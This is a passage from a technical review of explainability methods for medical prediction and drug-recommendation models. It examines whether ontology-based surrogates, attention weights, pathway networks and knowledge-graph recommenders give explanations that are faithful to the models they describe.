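A surrogate with high fidelity gives outputs similar to the model's for patients like those in the test, but it may reach them in a different way.

Model 1 from the earlier example recommends lisinopril mainly because of a cardiology visit. Suppose that 90 of 100 test patients have both a cardiology visit and nephropathy or have neither, and the other ten have just one of them. A tree with the single rule "if nephropathy, then lisinopril" would agree with model 1 on only those 90 patients. Its fidelity, measured as simple agreement, would be 90%, even though the rule leaves out the model's main reason. The same tree would agree with model 2, which relies on nephropathy, on all 100 patients.

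Masking can expose this kind of error. If the program deletes nephropathy from the record of a man who has seen a cardiologist, model 1 will still recommend lisinopril, and a tree trained on enough such cases will learn that nephropathy matters little. This is a good argument for Doctor XAI's design, whatever its fidelity scores. But the tree also needs the cardiology visit as an input, and a hierarchy of diagnoses doesn't include visits.

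### One tree for the whole model

Doctor XAI fits a new tree for each patient, whereas an older algorithm, Trepan, fits a single tree to the whole model. At each branch, Trepan generates artificial cases for the model to label, so it doesn't run out of data deep in the tree. It then chooses the question with the highest information gain (IG), meaning the one that best separates the model's outputs.

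Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed how the algorithm chooses questions. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, favours features that correspond to general concepts, on the theory that people understand these more easily. For a feature X in the ontology, the new score works out as

IG′(X) = IG(X) × log n(X) / log N

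where N is the number of concepts in the ontology and n(X) is the number that fall under X, counting X itself and the empty class. In an ontology of 100 concepts, "kidney disease" might have an n of 10 and "diabetic nephropathy" an n of 2. Their information gains would be multiplied by 0.5 and 0.15. If the gains were 0.2 and 0.5, the new scores would be 0.10 and 0.075, so the tree would ask about kidney disease even though nephropathy separates the model's outputs much better.

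A feature that is missing from the ontology scores zero. In a loan example, the ontology has no concept for credit history or education, so the tree can't use either, even if the network relies heavily on them. With an ontology of diseases, a tree fitted to model 1 could never include the cardiology visit.

Using the ontology lowered measured fidelity slightly. For a network that predicts heart disease, fidelity fell from 89.25% with ordinary Trepan to 88.17% with the ontology. For the loan network, it fell from 92.75% to 92.64%. These averages count every case equally, so we can't tell from them whether the lost agreement is concentrated in a few unusual patients.

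Confalonieri and colleagues also gave the trees to 63 volunteers, who were students, friends and acquaintances rather than a panel of doctors. When they used a tree to classify a case, the volunteers were right 94% of the time with the ontology and 87% without it, and they took an average of 24 seconds with it and 43 without. They also did better with the ontology when deciding whether a particular fact could affect the outcome (90% against 78%).

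The correct answers in that second task came from the tree rather than the network. One question was whether education could affect a loan decision. A volunteer who saw a tree without education in it and answered "no" would be counted as correct, even if education could change the network's decision. The study gives good evidence that Trepan Reloaded made the trees easier to use, but a clearer tree can also make people more likely to believe that the features it omits don't affect the network.

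### Explanations as ontology queries

A different approach is to require perfect agreement. Papi, Cima and colleagues, in *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm*, define an explanation as a query, which is a description written in the ontology's terms. A mapping links the classifier's inputs to those terms. The query η explains the classifier's output for a case i if

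1. i satisfies η, given the mapping and the ontology; and
2. every possible case that must satisfy η gets the same output as i.

An explanation is best if no other valid query covers a larger set of cases. A valid explanation has no exceptions, because the second condition applies to all possible cases, not just a sample.

Their example is a classifier that recommends a film if the average of its public and critics' ratings is at least 5 and its cast is not famous. The film to be explained is rated 10 by both the public and critics, and has a low budget and an unknown cast. In the ontology, any film rated 10 by either group is a cult movie, and any film with a low budget and an unknown cast is a B-movie. The best explanation for recommending the film is that it is both a cult movie and a B-movie.

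The classifier does recommend every film that fits this description, but it ignores budgets. The explanation includes a low budget because the ontology has no term for an unknown cast alone. The same could happen in medicine. Suppose a model recommends lisinopril for anyone with protein in the urine, and the only relevant term in the ontology is diabetic nephropathy, which the mapping defines as diabetes with protein in the urine. For a patient with both, "He has diabetic nephropathy" would be a valid explanation, but his doctor would wrongly conclude that his diabetes had influenced the model.

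The guarantee is also hard to check. Papi and colleagues prove that checking whether a query is a valid explanation is coNP-complete. One counterexample rules out a query, but no known method can quickly confirm every valid one. Just 30 yes-or-no inputs give more than a billion possible cases. The proof also assumes that the classifier is given as a logical formula over inputs with finitely many values.

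In *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models* (March 2026), Papi describes work on extending the method to ontologies that contain constant values. She classifies these explanations as abductive, meaning that they explain why a case received its output. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies abductive explanations to critical symptoms.

*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* gives up the guarantee and looks for queries that fit a sample. It illustrates the idea with a classifier that listens to recordings of coughs and decides who should seek medical advice. Doctors have described five patients in SNOMED CT's terms:

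| Patient | Findings | Classifier's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sore throat | No need for a doctor |
| 2 | Shortness of breath | No need for a doctor |
| 3 | Sore throat, shortness of breath | Seek advice |
| 4 | Sore throat, dry cough | Seek advice |
| 5 | Sore throat, loose cough | Seek advice |

In SNOMED CT, coughs and shortness of breath are both lung findings, so the query "a sore throat and a lung finding" picks out exactly the three patients the classifier would send to a doctor. But the query "two findings" would pick out the same three. The classifier also received only the audio, not the doctors' descriptions. The paper acknowledges that nobody can know whether the classifier uses these concepts, and that a richer vocabulary makes it easier to find a query that fits by chance. SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of concepts, so a perfect fit on a small sample is weak evidence.

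### Attribution first, medical knowledge second

Developers can also work in the opposite order. They first estimate how much each input contributed to the output, a step called attribution, and then add medical knowledge about the inputs that contributed most.

In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023), a neural network used the age group, sex and past diagnoses of people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes to predict whether they would develop chronic kidney disease within 360 days. SHAP, a common attribution method, divided each prediction among these inputs by estimating how the prediction would change without each input. If high blood pressure came out as important, the program searched the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines for an answer to "What can be done for essential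 hypertension?"

Only the SHAP scores depend on the network. The guideline passage depends on the name of the diagnosis, and it covers how to treat high blood pressure in people with diabetes, not why high blood pressure raised this patient's predicted risk.

Each part can fail separately. SHAP scores are estimates, and Chari and colleagues caution that researchers still dispute how reliable they are. In the search, the best language model's top answer was relevant less than half the time for 71 questions about diagnoses. Using medical vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, to filter out passages about unrelated diseases helped only a little.

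Four clinicians tried the system on patients from a group of 20 at high risk. One asked, "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD [chronic kidney disease] risk?" The main advantage of starting with attribution is that it reveals when the network is responding to something odd like the skull fracture, which a program that only searched for medical reasons would have left out. The researchers also found that the diabetes guidelines did not cover some of the factors the network had picked up. A missing passage could therefore mean either that the network had learned something spurious or that the factor was outside the guidelines' scope.

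A more recent system filters out such oddities. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, explain a network that classifies brain scans as normal ageing, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. An attribution method scores each point in the scan by its relevance to the output. The program totals these scores for each brain region and divides by the region's size. It also measures each region's volume and, for cortical regions, thickness.

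Each of the three measures becomes a w-score, which expresses how far the patient is from healthy people after adjusting for age, sex, brain size and the strength of the scanner's magnet:

w = (observed value − expected value) / standard deviation among healthy people

The written explanation mentions a region only if every measure that applies to it is more than two standard deviations from normal. The program then uses an ontology of brain anatomy to merge neighbouring regions. For one 68-year-old woman, it reduced a list of five abnormal areas to the left temporal lobe and a nearby fluid-filled space.

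The explanation would omit a region with normal volume and thickness even if the network relied on it heavily, with a relevance score of 6. A doctor might discover from such a region that the network was using a flaw in the scan. The wording can also mislead, because the program averages the w-scores for relevance, volume and thickness and calls the result mild, moderate or strong. Scores of 2.1, 4.5 and 3.0, for example, average 3.2 and would produce "moderate". That word combines the network's behaviour with the state of the patient's brain, and a reader can't separate the two unless the report also lists the individual scores, as this system's summary does.

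Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture the network's whole decision process. In their main numerical test, they grouped patients by relevance scores alone and then with volume and thickness added. The second grouping matched the patients' diagnoses somewhat better, with an agreement score of 0.43 rather than 0.39. This suggests that volume and thickness contain additional information about the disease, but it isn't evidence that the explanations describe the network more accurately.

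*NEURON* predicts in-hospital deaths among patients with acute heart failure, then passes SHAP scores, the patient's notes and curated medical knowledge to a language model, which writes a single explanation. Only the SHAP scores come from analysing the prediction model.

More recent work fits surrogates to larger models. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models. *X-FEMR* (2026) fits a surrogate to CLMBR-T-Base, a general-purpose model of health records, and then applies SHAP to the surrogate. The SHAP scores therefore describe CLMBR-T-Base only to the extent that the surrogate matches it.

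*X-FEMR* also calculates what share of the events important to the surrogate are known clinical predictors, and uses this share to compare surrogates trained on yes-or-no predictions with those trained on probabilities. It usefully separates this measure from how well the surrogate reproduces the model's predictions. But a higher share doesn't mean a surrogate copies the model better, because an accurate surrogate of a flawed model should have a low share.

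## Recommenders that take the ontology as input

The ontologies in Doctor XAI and Trepan Reloaded had no effect on the predictions they helped explain. Other developers give the ontology to the model before or during training. Several research groups have replaced the real knowledge with nonsense to test whether the model uses the ontology.

### GRAM

*GRAM* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used a hierarchy of diagnoses to help a neural network handle rare diseases. Such a network learns a vector of numbers for each diagnosis code. If a code appears in only a few records, its vector will be unreliable. GRAM therefore mixes in the vectors of the more general classes above the code, which the network can learn from many more patients.

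Each code and each class has a basic vector, e. The vector that GRAM uses for code i is a weighted average over the code itself and its ancestors:

gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ

The attention weights αᵢⱼ come from a small network that scores how well the code and each ancestor fit together. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

f(eᵢ, eⱼ) = u · tanh(W[eᵢ; eⱼ] + b)

αᵢⱼ = exp(f(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(f(eᵢ, eₖ))

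Here [eᵢ; eⱼ] is the vectors eᵢ and eⱼ joined end to end, and u, W and b are learned. Suppose the hierarchy places diabetic nephropathy under chronic kidney disease, and chronic kidney disease under urinary disease. If their scores are 0, 0.9 and 0.4 in that order, their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. GRAM adds up the vectors g for all the codes in a visit and passes the sequence of visits to a second network, which makes the prediction. Training adjusts all of these parts together.

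Choi and colleagues predicted the next visit's diagnoses for 7,499 intensive-care patients and heart failure in a separate group of 30,727 patients. As a control, they trained a version that gave each code five ancestors picked at random from the hierarchy. The diagnosis columns below show the share of diagnoses that appeared among the model's top 20 guesses.

| Version | Rarest fifth of diagnoses | Second-rarest fifth | Most common fifth | Heart failure (AUC) |
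|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, with starting vectors based on which codes occur together | 6.7% | 17.9% | 62.7% | 0.845 |
| GRAM, with random starting vectors | 5.6% | 10.2% | 63.6% | 0.845 |
| GRAM, with random ancestors | 3.3% | 7.1% | 44.9% | 0.823 |
| No hierarchy | 4.5% | 7.3% | 62.4% | 0.831 |
| Each code replaced by its parent | 5.8% | 13.3% | 63.9% | 0.826 |

The best version found 17.9% of the diagnoses in the second-rarest group, against 7.3% without the hierarchy. The random-ancestor version started from random vectors, so it is fairer to compare it with the second row, where the gap is smaller (10.2% against 7.1%). Real ancestors still did better in every column. Random ancestors did worse than no hierarchy, presumably because they mixed unrelated diseases into each code's vector.

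This is good evidence that the content of the hierarchy affected accuracy, but the control has two weaknesses. The hierarchy and the diagnosis groups that the model had to predict came from the same classification system, so the real ancestors partly matched the answer categories. The heart failure task avoids this problem, and its gap was 0.022. Random assignment also destroyed the hierarchy's shape, in which codes with the same parent share all their ancestors. Shuffling the codes among the existing positions would have changed the content but kept the shape.

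Much of the benefit didn't require attention weights, either. Replacing each code with its parent raised the figure for the second-rarest diagnoses to 13.3% and gave the best result for the most common ones.

Choi and colleagues also present the weights as a way to understand the model. For a rare kind of collapsed lung with few sibling codes, most of the weight went to the most general ancestor. For ordinary high blood pressure, which is very common in the records, nearly all the weight went to the code itself. The weights make sense as an account of how GRAM builds its vectors.

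GRAM's weights are much weaker as an explanation of a prediction for one patient, because the formula for them contains nothing about the patient. Everyone with diabetic nephropathy gets the same weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. *Contrastive Learning of Temporal Distinctiveness for Survival Analysis in Electronic Health Records* (2023) nevertheless uses GRAM's weights as one way to interpret its own model, and plots them for a lung diagnosis and its two ancestors.

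A large weight doesn't imply a large effect, either. Suppose a recommender built like GRAM scored lisinopril by multiplying g by a fixed vector r. Each ancestor would contribute αᵢⱼ(r · eⱼ) to the score. If r · e is 4 for nephropathy, 0.2 for chronic kidney disease and 0.1 for urinary disease, the contributions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.03. Chronic kidney disease has the largest weight, but nephropathy contributes 86% of the score.

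### Drug recommenders with built-in hierarchies

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OntoMedRec*, applied a similar idea to prescribing. They first trained vectors on the ontologies alone, using ICD-9 for diagnoses and procedures and a World Health Organization classification for drugs. Small networks scored, from 0 to 1, whether one concept was the parent, ancestor or sibling of another. Training pushed the scores towards satisfying rules such as

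parent(x, y) and parent(x, z) → sibling(y, z)

parent(x, y) and parent(y, z) → ancestor(x, z)

Next, they brought drugs and diagnoses together using a list of indications. They treated a drug for a general condition as a treatment for every condition under it, a permissive inference that Besnard and colleagues' rules also allow. Finally, they loaded the vectors into five existing drug recommenders and continued training on patient records.

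Tan and colleagues measured success with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of drugs on both the recommended and the prescribed list divided by the number on at least one of them. Of the five recommenders, RETAIN improved most, from 0.543 to 0.554 overall and from 0.506 to 0.523 for patients on several rarely prescribed drugs. The other four changed by between −0.001 and +0.006 overall, and their gains for patients on rarely prescribed drugs were smaller than the reported variation.

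The comparison used random starting vectors rather than a scrambled ontology, so it doesn't separate the value of correct axioms from the value of extra training. The way a model receives the axioms also matters. When Tan and colleagues trained two standard graph networks on the same ontologies, RETAIN's score fell to about 0.43.

The recommender no longer uses the ontology once it is running. The last stage of training does not require the vectors to keep satisfying the rules, so they might satisfy the inclusion axiom "lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor" at the start of that stage but not at the end.

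A more recent model, LINKO, learns from the diagnosis, drug and procedure ontologies together. It passes information up and down each hierarchy and between concepts at the same level. *Multi-Ontology Integration with Dual-Axis Propagation for Medical Concept Representation* (2025) reports that removing any part of this design made predictions worse. Leaving out diagnoses harmed diagnosis prediction the most, and leaving out procedures harmed it the least. These results show that each part helps, but not whether it helps because its medical content is correct.

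*KAT-GNN* (2025) comes closer to testing that. Its model predicts risks from patient records, and the paper compares links derived from an ontology with the same number of random links. In a graph of diagnoses, the AUC was 0.765 with the ontology's links and 0.759 with random ones, a statistically significant difference. In a graph of laboratory measurements, the AUC was 0.924 with the ontology's links and 0.923 with random ones. The paper attributes the gains to medically meaningful relations, but if so, those relations contributed very little to the predictions.

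### The dispute over attention

GRAM uses the same attention weights for every patient, while most models with attention compute new weights for each record. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether these per-record weights explain a model's output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that read text, including two that read hospital discharge summaries. One detected diabetes, and the other distinguished chronic from acute anaemia. The network turns each word t into a vector hₜ, and its prediction is

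ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ)

If the weights α show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace measured how much the output changed when they left out each word, then compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.44 in the two medical tasks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. They suspect this is because the network can mix information from all the other words into each word's vector hₜ. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention agreed much better with a related measure based on gradients (0.68 to 0.81 in the medical tasks).

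Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give almost the same output. Such weights exist whenever several words push the prediction the same way. If θ · h is 2 for both "insulin" and "metformin", moving all the attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. They often found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was patients whom the network identified as diabetic. Changing the weights did change the prediction for them, probably because a few words in their summaries reveal the diagnosis.

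Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from any working model. Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text, while a real network computes its weights with parts trained along with the rest of the model. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score for diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706 and for anaemia from 0.938 to 0.899, but made almost no difference in sorting news articles. They then trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For diabetes, one such network kept an F1 of 0.775 although its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. So alternative weights exist in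 working models, though they were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

In their last test, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. For diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with alternative weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights had evidently captured something useful about the words. For anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931).

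Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other methods exist for that purpose.

Later studies of patient records are more favourable to attention, with qualifications. *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (2023) found that deleting the inputs with the highest attention weights worsened predictions of death after a stroke more than deleting the inputs ranked highest by SHAP. But the attention weights came from one model and the SHAP scores from others, so the difference may have arisen because the attention model was more sensitive to missing inputs.

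Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared six methods on the same models, which predicted death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The score combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion measures described earlier. The best method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that weight. It beat random rankings in all six comparisons and each of the other methods in at least four. It was also about 15 times faster than the next-best method.

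That result doesn't support using raw attention weights as explanations, because they were not among the six methods. The gradient adds information about an input's effect on the score. This information was missing in the lisinopril example, where chronic kidney disease had a large weight but little effect on the score.

### Real and random pathways

Some biomedical networks build the knowledge into their wiring. A biological pathway is a set of genes or proteins that work together, such as those that repair DNA. In a pathway network, each unit in the first layer stands for one pathway and receives input only from that pathway's genes:

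h = σ((M ∘ W)x)

The matrix M has a 1 where a gene belongs to a pathway and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it entry by entry with the weights W removes the connections between genes and pathways they don't belong to. If the "DNA repair" unit strongly affects a prediction, researchers may cite DNA repair as the reason.

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, retrained 15 such models with random pathways, keeping the number of connections but replacing the genes. The tasks included predicting cancer survival, drug effects and Alzheimer's disease. Over 20 runs per model, three models did significantly better with random pathways, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. One Alzheimer's model had an AUC of 0.974 either way. Caranzano and colleagues attribute the benefit of pathways largely to fewer connections, which make a network easier to train on data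 from few patients.

These results weaken any explanation that relies on the units' names. In the random version, the unit labelled "DNA repair" receives an arbitrary set of genes, so its label is meaningless, yet the predictions are just as good. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a unit's label in the real version describes what the unit does.

The study is less convincing when it suggests that the versions with real and random pathways offer similar insight into disease. In one cancer model, the 100 most important features included 21 known tumour genes when the pathways were real and 20 when they were random. But in two other models, the two versions' feature rankings correlated at only 0.4 and 0.56, so the versions reached similar accuracy while relying on noticeably different inputs.

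Some other models depend more on the real links in their graphs. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) predicts how drugs change gene activity. Shuffling the links in its graph lowered the correlation between predicted and true changes from 0.708 to 0.537, below the correlation for simpler networks without a graph.

Outside medicine, *KG4RecEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained ten recommenders of films, books and music on knowledge graphs with false facts. Only one got steadily worse as the share of false facts rose. The ranking scores of the other nine stayed between 87% and 102% of their original values, even when every fact was false.

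### Corrupting the graph after training

In controls that involve retraining, the model can adapt to the corrupted knowledge. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) prevented this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained each model on a real knowledge graph, froze the model, corrupted every link in the graph, and measured the model's performance again.

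None of the tasks were clinical. The models RN and MHGRN used a graph of everyday facts to answer commonsense questions from the CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA collections. KGCN and RippleNet recommended music and films.

One kind of corruption replaced each link's relation with the least plausible alternative. In another, a program learned by trial and error to choose implausible relations that did little harm to performance. A third deleted all but ten links. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the questions and AUC × 100 for the recommendations.

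| Task and model | No graph | Real graph | Least plausible relations | Relations chosen by the program | Nearly all links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, RN | 53.4 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | 53.4 | 57.2 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 51.0 |
| OpenBookQA, RN | 62.0 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| OpenBookQA, MHGRN | 62.0 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Music, KGCN | 50.8 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 51.0 |
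| Music, RippleNet | 50.8 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.3 | 46.0 |
| Films, KGCN | 91.3 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 90.4 |
| Films, RippleNet | 91.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 90.2 |

The OpenBookQA models lost almost no accuracy when nearly the whole graph was removed. They still beat the model without a graph by about five points, so that advantage can't have come from the links available at test time. The CommonsenseQA models did depend on the graph, since ordinary corruption wiped out its whole benefit. The program preserved about half of the benefit, but only because Raman and colleagues had designed it to find corruptions that would do little harm to the models' accuracy.

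The recommenders relied on the links but not on what the links meant. If a drug recommender behaved this way, changing "may treat" to "contraindicated with" throughout its graph would leave its recommendations almost unchanged. But an explanation that quoted the link would change from a reason to prescribe the drug to a reason to avoid it.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths to which MHGRN gave the most attention weight on questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths for OpenBookQA scored 0.357 for readability with the real graph and 0.199 with the corrupted one. For CommonsenseQA, the scores were 0.360 and 0.353. Ratings of the paths' relevance to the answer were between 0.08 and 0.12 for both graphs. The raters agreed only slightly, so the small differences mean little, but even the paths from the real graph made poor explanations.

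### What unchanged accuracy proves

Write f_K for a model trained on the real knowledge base K, f_K′ for one trained on a corrupted version K′, and A for accuracy. The two kinds of test make different comparisons:

retrained: A(f_K, K) against A(f_K′, K′)

frozen: A(f_K, K) against A(f_K, K′)

If accuracy is the same after retraining, a model can do the task equally well without the ontology's real content, so good predictions are weak evidence that a model uses the medical knowledge. But f_K may still use that knowledge, because the test compares two different models. For example, f_K could recommend lisinopril through the class of chronic kidney disease, while the retrained model learned a separate association for each kidney code. An explanation that cites the class might then be faithful to f_K but not to the retrained model.

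A frozen test is better evidence on faithfulness because it examines the model that the explanation is about. If corrupting a link doesn't change f_K's output for a patient, that output didn't require the link to be correct, so an explanation that presents the link as necessary is wrong.

However, a model can be equally accurate with both graphs and still give different outputs, so a tester has to compare outputs patient by patient. Suppose a model makes the right yes-or-no recommendation for 80 of 100 patients with either graph. The corruption could have turned 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, changing the recommendations for 40 patients.

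A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. A frozen model may do worse only because its input has become unusual, as with deleted codes. If the model is retrained, a fall like the one in GRAM's control shows that the real hierarchy helps on average, but not which recommendations it influenced.

For a model like GRAM, a tester could freeze the network, replace the vector for chronic kidney disease in one patient's record, and compare the change in output with the effect of replacing other ancestors. This test would not work for OntoMedRec's ontology, because only the trained vectors remain in the finished recommender. Even in GRAM, a large change would show only that the vector affected the output. The ontology supplies the vector's name and position, but training on patient records determines its numbers, which may reflect how doctors treat kidney patients more than the disease itself.

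## Recommenders that compute through the knowledge base

GRAM's vectors are named after medical concepts, but their values are learned. Some developers try to avoid this mismatch by computing the score from medical statements. The explanation can then reproduce the calculation, which would make it faithful by construction.

Consider a recommender that scores lisinopril by adding up points that doctors have attached to axioms:

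score = 3·(chronic kidney disease) + 2·(high blood pressure) − 10·(previous angioedema)

The man with diabetic nephropathy scores 3 if his blood pressure is normal. If his throat once swelled on ramipril, his score drops to −7, and the explanation shows the −10 term. A doctor can recompute the score from the explanation, and deleting a term changes the score by exactly the amount shown.

The guarantee doesn't extend to steps outside this calculation, such as translating the man's codes into "chronic kidney disease".

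### Evidence scored beside the drug

*Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs* presents TraceDR, which recommends drugs from a Chinese medical knowledge graph and shows supporting facts. Its developers describe the recommendations as traceable by design.

TraceDR starts with a keyword search, using the patient's disease and symptoms as the query. It keeps the 50 drugs whose listed diseases, ingredients and contraindications match best, and adds any drugs the patient already takes. It then writes out the graph's facts about each drug as short texts, and links each text to the drugs, diseases and ingredients it mentions.

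A language model turns the patient's record and every item in this small graph into vectors. Over three rounds, each item's vector absorbs those of its neighbours, weighted by how well they match the patient. TraceDR then scores drugs and facts separately:

drug score = d · B₁p

fact score = e · B₂p

Here d, e and p are the vectors for a drug, a fact and the patient, and B₁ and B₂ are tables of learned weights.

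TraceDR does not use the fact score to compute the drug score. Replacing B₂ with random numbers after training would change the evidence it displays but not the drugs it recommends. The texts can still affect the recommendation, because their vectors flow into the drugs' vectors during the three rounds. But the text with the highest fact score need not be the one that raised the drug's score most. Training on both tasks together may make these the same text more often, but does not guarantee it.

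Deleting the top-ranked text could show whether it affects the recommendation, but TraceDR's developers evaluated only the recommended drugs. They give one example of the evidence, for a pregnant 26-year-old with soft tissue rheumatism. TraceDR recommended a drug for her and displayed evidence that it treats rheumatoid arthritis, a different disease. A remedy for muscle and joint pain ranked outside the top five, and the developers cite its contraindication in pregnancy. They could have tested this explanation by removing "pregnant" from her record and checking whether the remedy moved up.

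A doctor can read the facts and, with some effort, reconstruct the word search, but can't interpret the vectors or learned weights. The search missed relevant drugs in 30.6% of cases, and no later step could recover them.

TraceDR's F1 on 4,200 test patients was 0.361, compared with 0.314 for a simple search by similarity of meaning and 0.307 for the better of two standard graph networks. The developers generated the patients from the same knowledge graph with help from a language model, so the test favours systems that use the graph.

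*Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence* (Raghu, Guttag and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with a similar split but gives the second output a more modest name, "supporting evidence". The network predicts a heart patient's risk of dying within six months from an electrocardiogram and eight routine items, such as age and blood pressure. It also estimates five quantities that doctors often can't measure easily, including cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute. During training, equations for blood flow tie these estimates to the patient's actual blood pressure and heart rate. In patients with a measured cardiac output, the estimates distinguished low from normal with an F1 of 0.78.

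The network does not calculate the predicted risk from these estimates. Raghu and colleagues say a causal link between the two is not guaranteed, so they call the estimates "supporting evidence" rather than an explanation. The two also agree partly because training rewards the network for estimates typical of patients at the predicted risk. The network therefore learns to pair high risk with low cardiac output, and a doctor shouldn't take the pairing as a sign that one led to the other.

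### A score made of explicit matches

Das (2026), in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*, describes CKG Reasoner, a diagnostic program with no weights learned from patients' outcomes. Das drew the medical knowledge mainly from the guidance of public health agencies and set the numbers by judgement. For each disease, a finding has ratings for specificity (g), importance (I), support when it fits (S) and contradiction when it doesn't (C). The program measures how well the patient's finding matches the disease's expected one, from 0 to 1, and calls this match m:

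points for = f(m) · max(g, 0) · I · S

points against = f(1 − m) · C

f(m) = 1 / (1 + 0.05e^(−10(m − 0.85)))

The function f rises from 0.004 for no match to 0.38 for half a match and 0.99 for a full match. Suppose a low platelet count has a specificity of 0.85 for dengue, an importance of 0.75, a support of 0.8 and a contradiction of 0.2. A patient who fully matches this finding gets 0.50 points for dengue and almost none against it, while a patient who doesn't match it at all gets 0.20 points against dengue.

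The program adds up the points and divides them by the total a textbook case would get on the same findings. It combines the result with two measures of how closely the patient's main findings resemble the disease's profile. It ignores missing findings. A single decisive finding, such as a positive laboratory test, sets the score to 1.

Anyone with a calculator could check this score. The mapping from hospital data to findings is also explicit, but it needs a separate check. In one dataset, the column "MAL" records malaise, but a programmer could easily have read it as malaria. The program would then have accurately traced a calculation that used the wrong finding.

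The diagnoses in Das's results come from a further step that uses k-means, a method that groups similar cases. It divides each cohort into two groups based on the evidence total, the two resemblance measures and the share of relevant findings on record. A patient's diagnosis therefore depends partly on who else is in the cohort, but the trace of the score does not include those people.

The table compares these diagnoses with logistic regression, a simple model trained on outcomes.

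| Cohort | Patients | Accuracy, CKG Reasoner | Accuracy, logistic regression | F1, CKG Reasoner | F1, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, with antibody and antigen tests | 1,000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Dengue, mostly blood counts | 1,523 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.634 | 0.682 |
| Malaria | 2,190 | 0.707 | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Influenza | 4,569 | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.842 | 0.826 |
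| Dengue, four blood measures | 989 | 0.914 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.943 |
| Dengue, symptoms and blood counts | 1,018 | 0.893 | 0.990 | 0.917 | 0.993 |

Das cautions that the comparison is not matched, because the regression figures come from held-out patients and the K-means figures from whole cohorts. Neither method did well on the 1,523 patients in the dengue cohort. Since 68% of them had the disease, diagnosing everyone with dengue would have given an accuracy of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.81.

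In the influenza cohort, a diagnosis can differ sharply from the trace. Results from PCR, a test for the virus's genetic material, matched the recorded diagnosis exactly, and the knowledge base treats a positive result as decisive. If that rule worked as written, all 1,493 patients with influenza had an influenza score of 1. Yet the reported accuracy implies that K-means put roughly 340 of them in the group without influenza. A doctor reading one of their traces would see influenza scored as certain next to a negative diagnosis.

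Using PCR in this way also makes the task partly circular. When Das removed both PCR and the rapid antigen test, accuracy fell from 0.906 to 0.539. Setting every importance rating to 1, however, left the malaria and influenza groups unchanged, so a trace with a finding labeled "critical" would describe the score correctly but would not help explain those diagnoses.

Das did not test the program prospectively, check whether its scores could serve as probabilities, or compare it with stronger learned models such as random forests. The program has a rule for excluding a disease, but no disease file contained a finding that could trigger it.

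### Rule traces and wrong axioms

In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) added an engine that turns the reasoner's output into rule traces and recommendations. One rule recommends a dengue antigen test if the patient's record has no result for it and the test is on a list of approved actions. In this system, the rule in the trace is the one that triggered the recommendation. The researchers replayed the rules on 90 traces from 30 patients and got the same recommendations every time.

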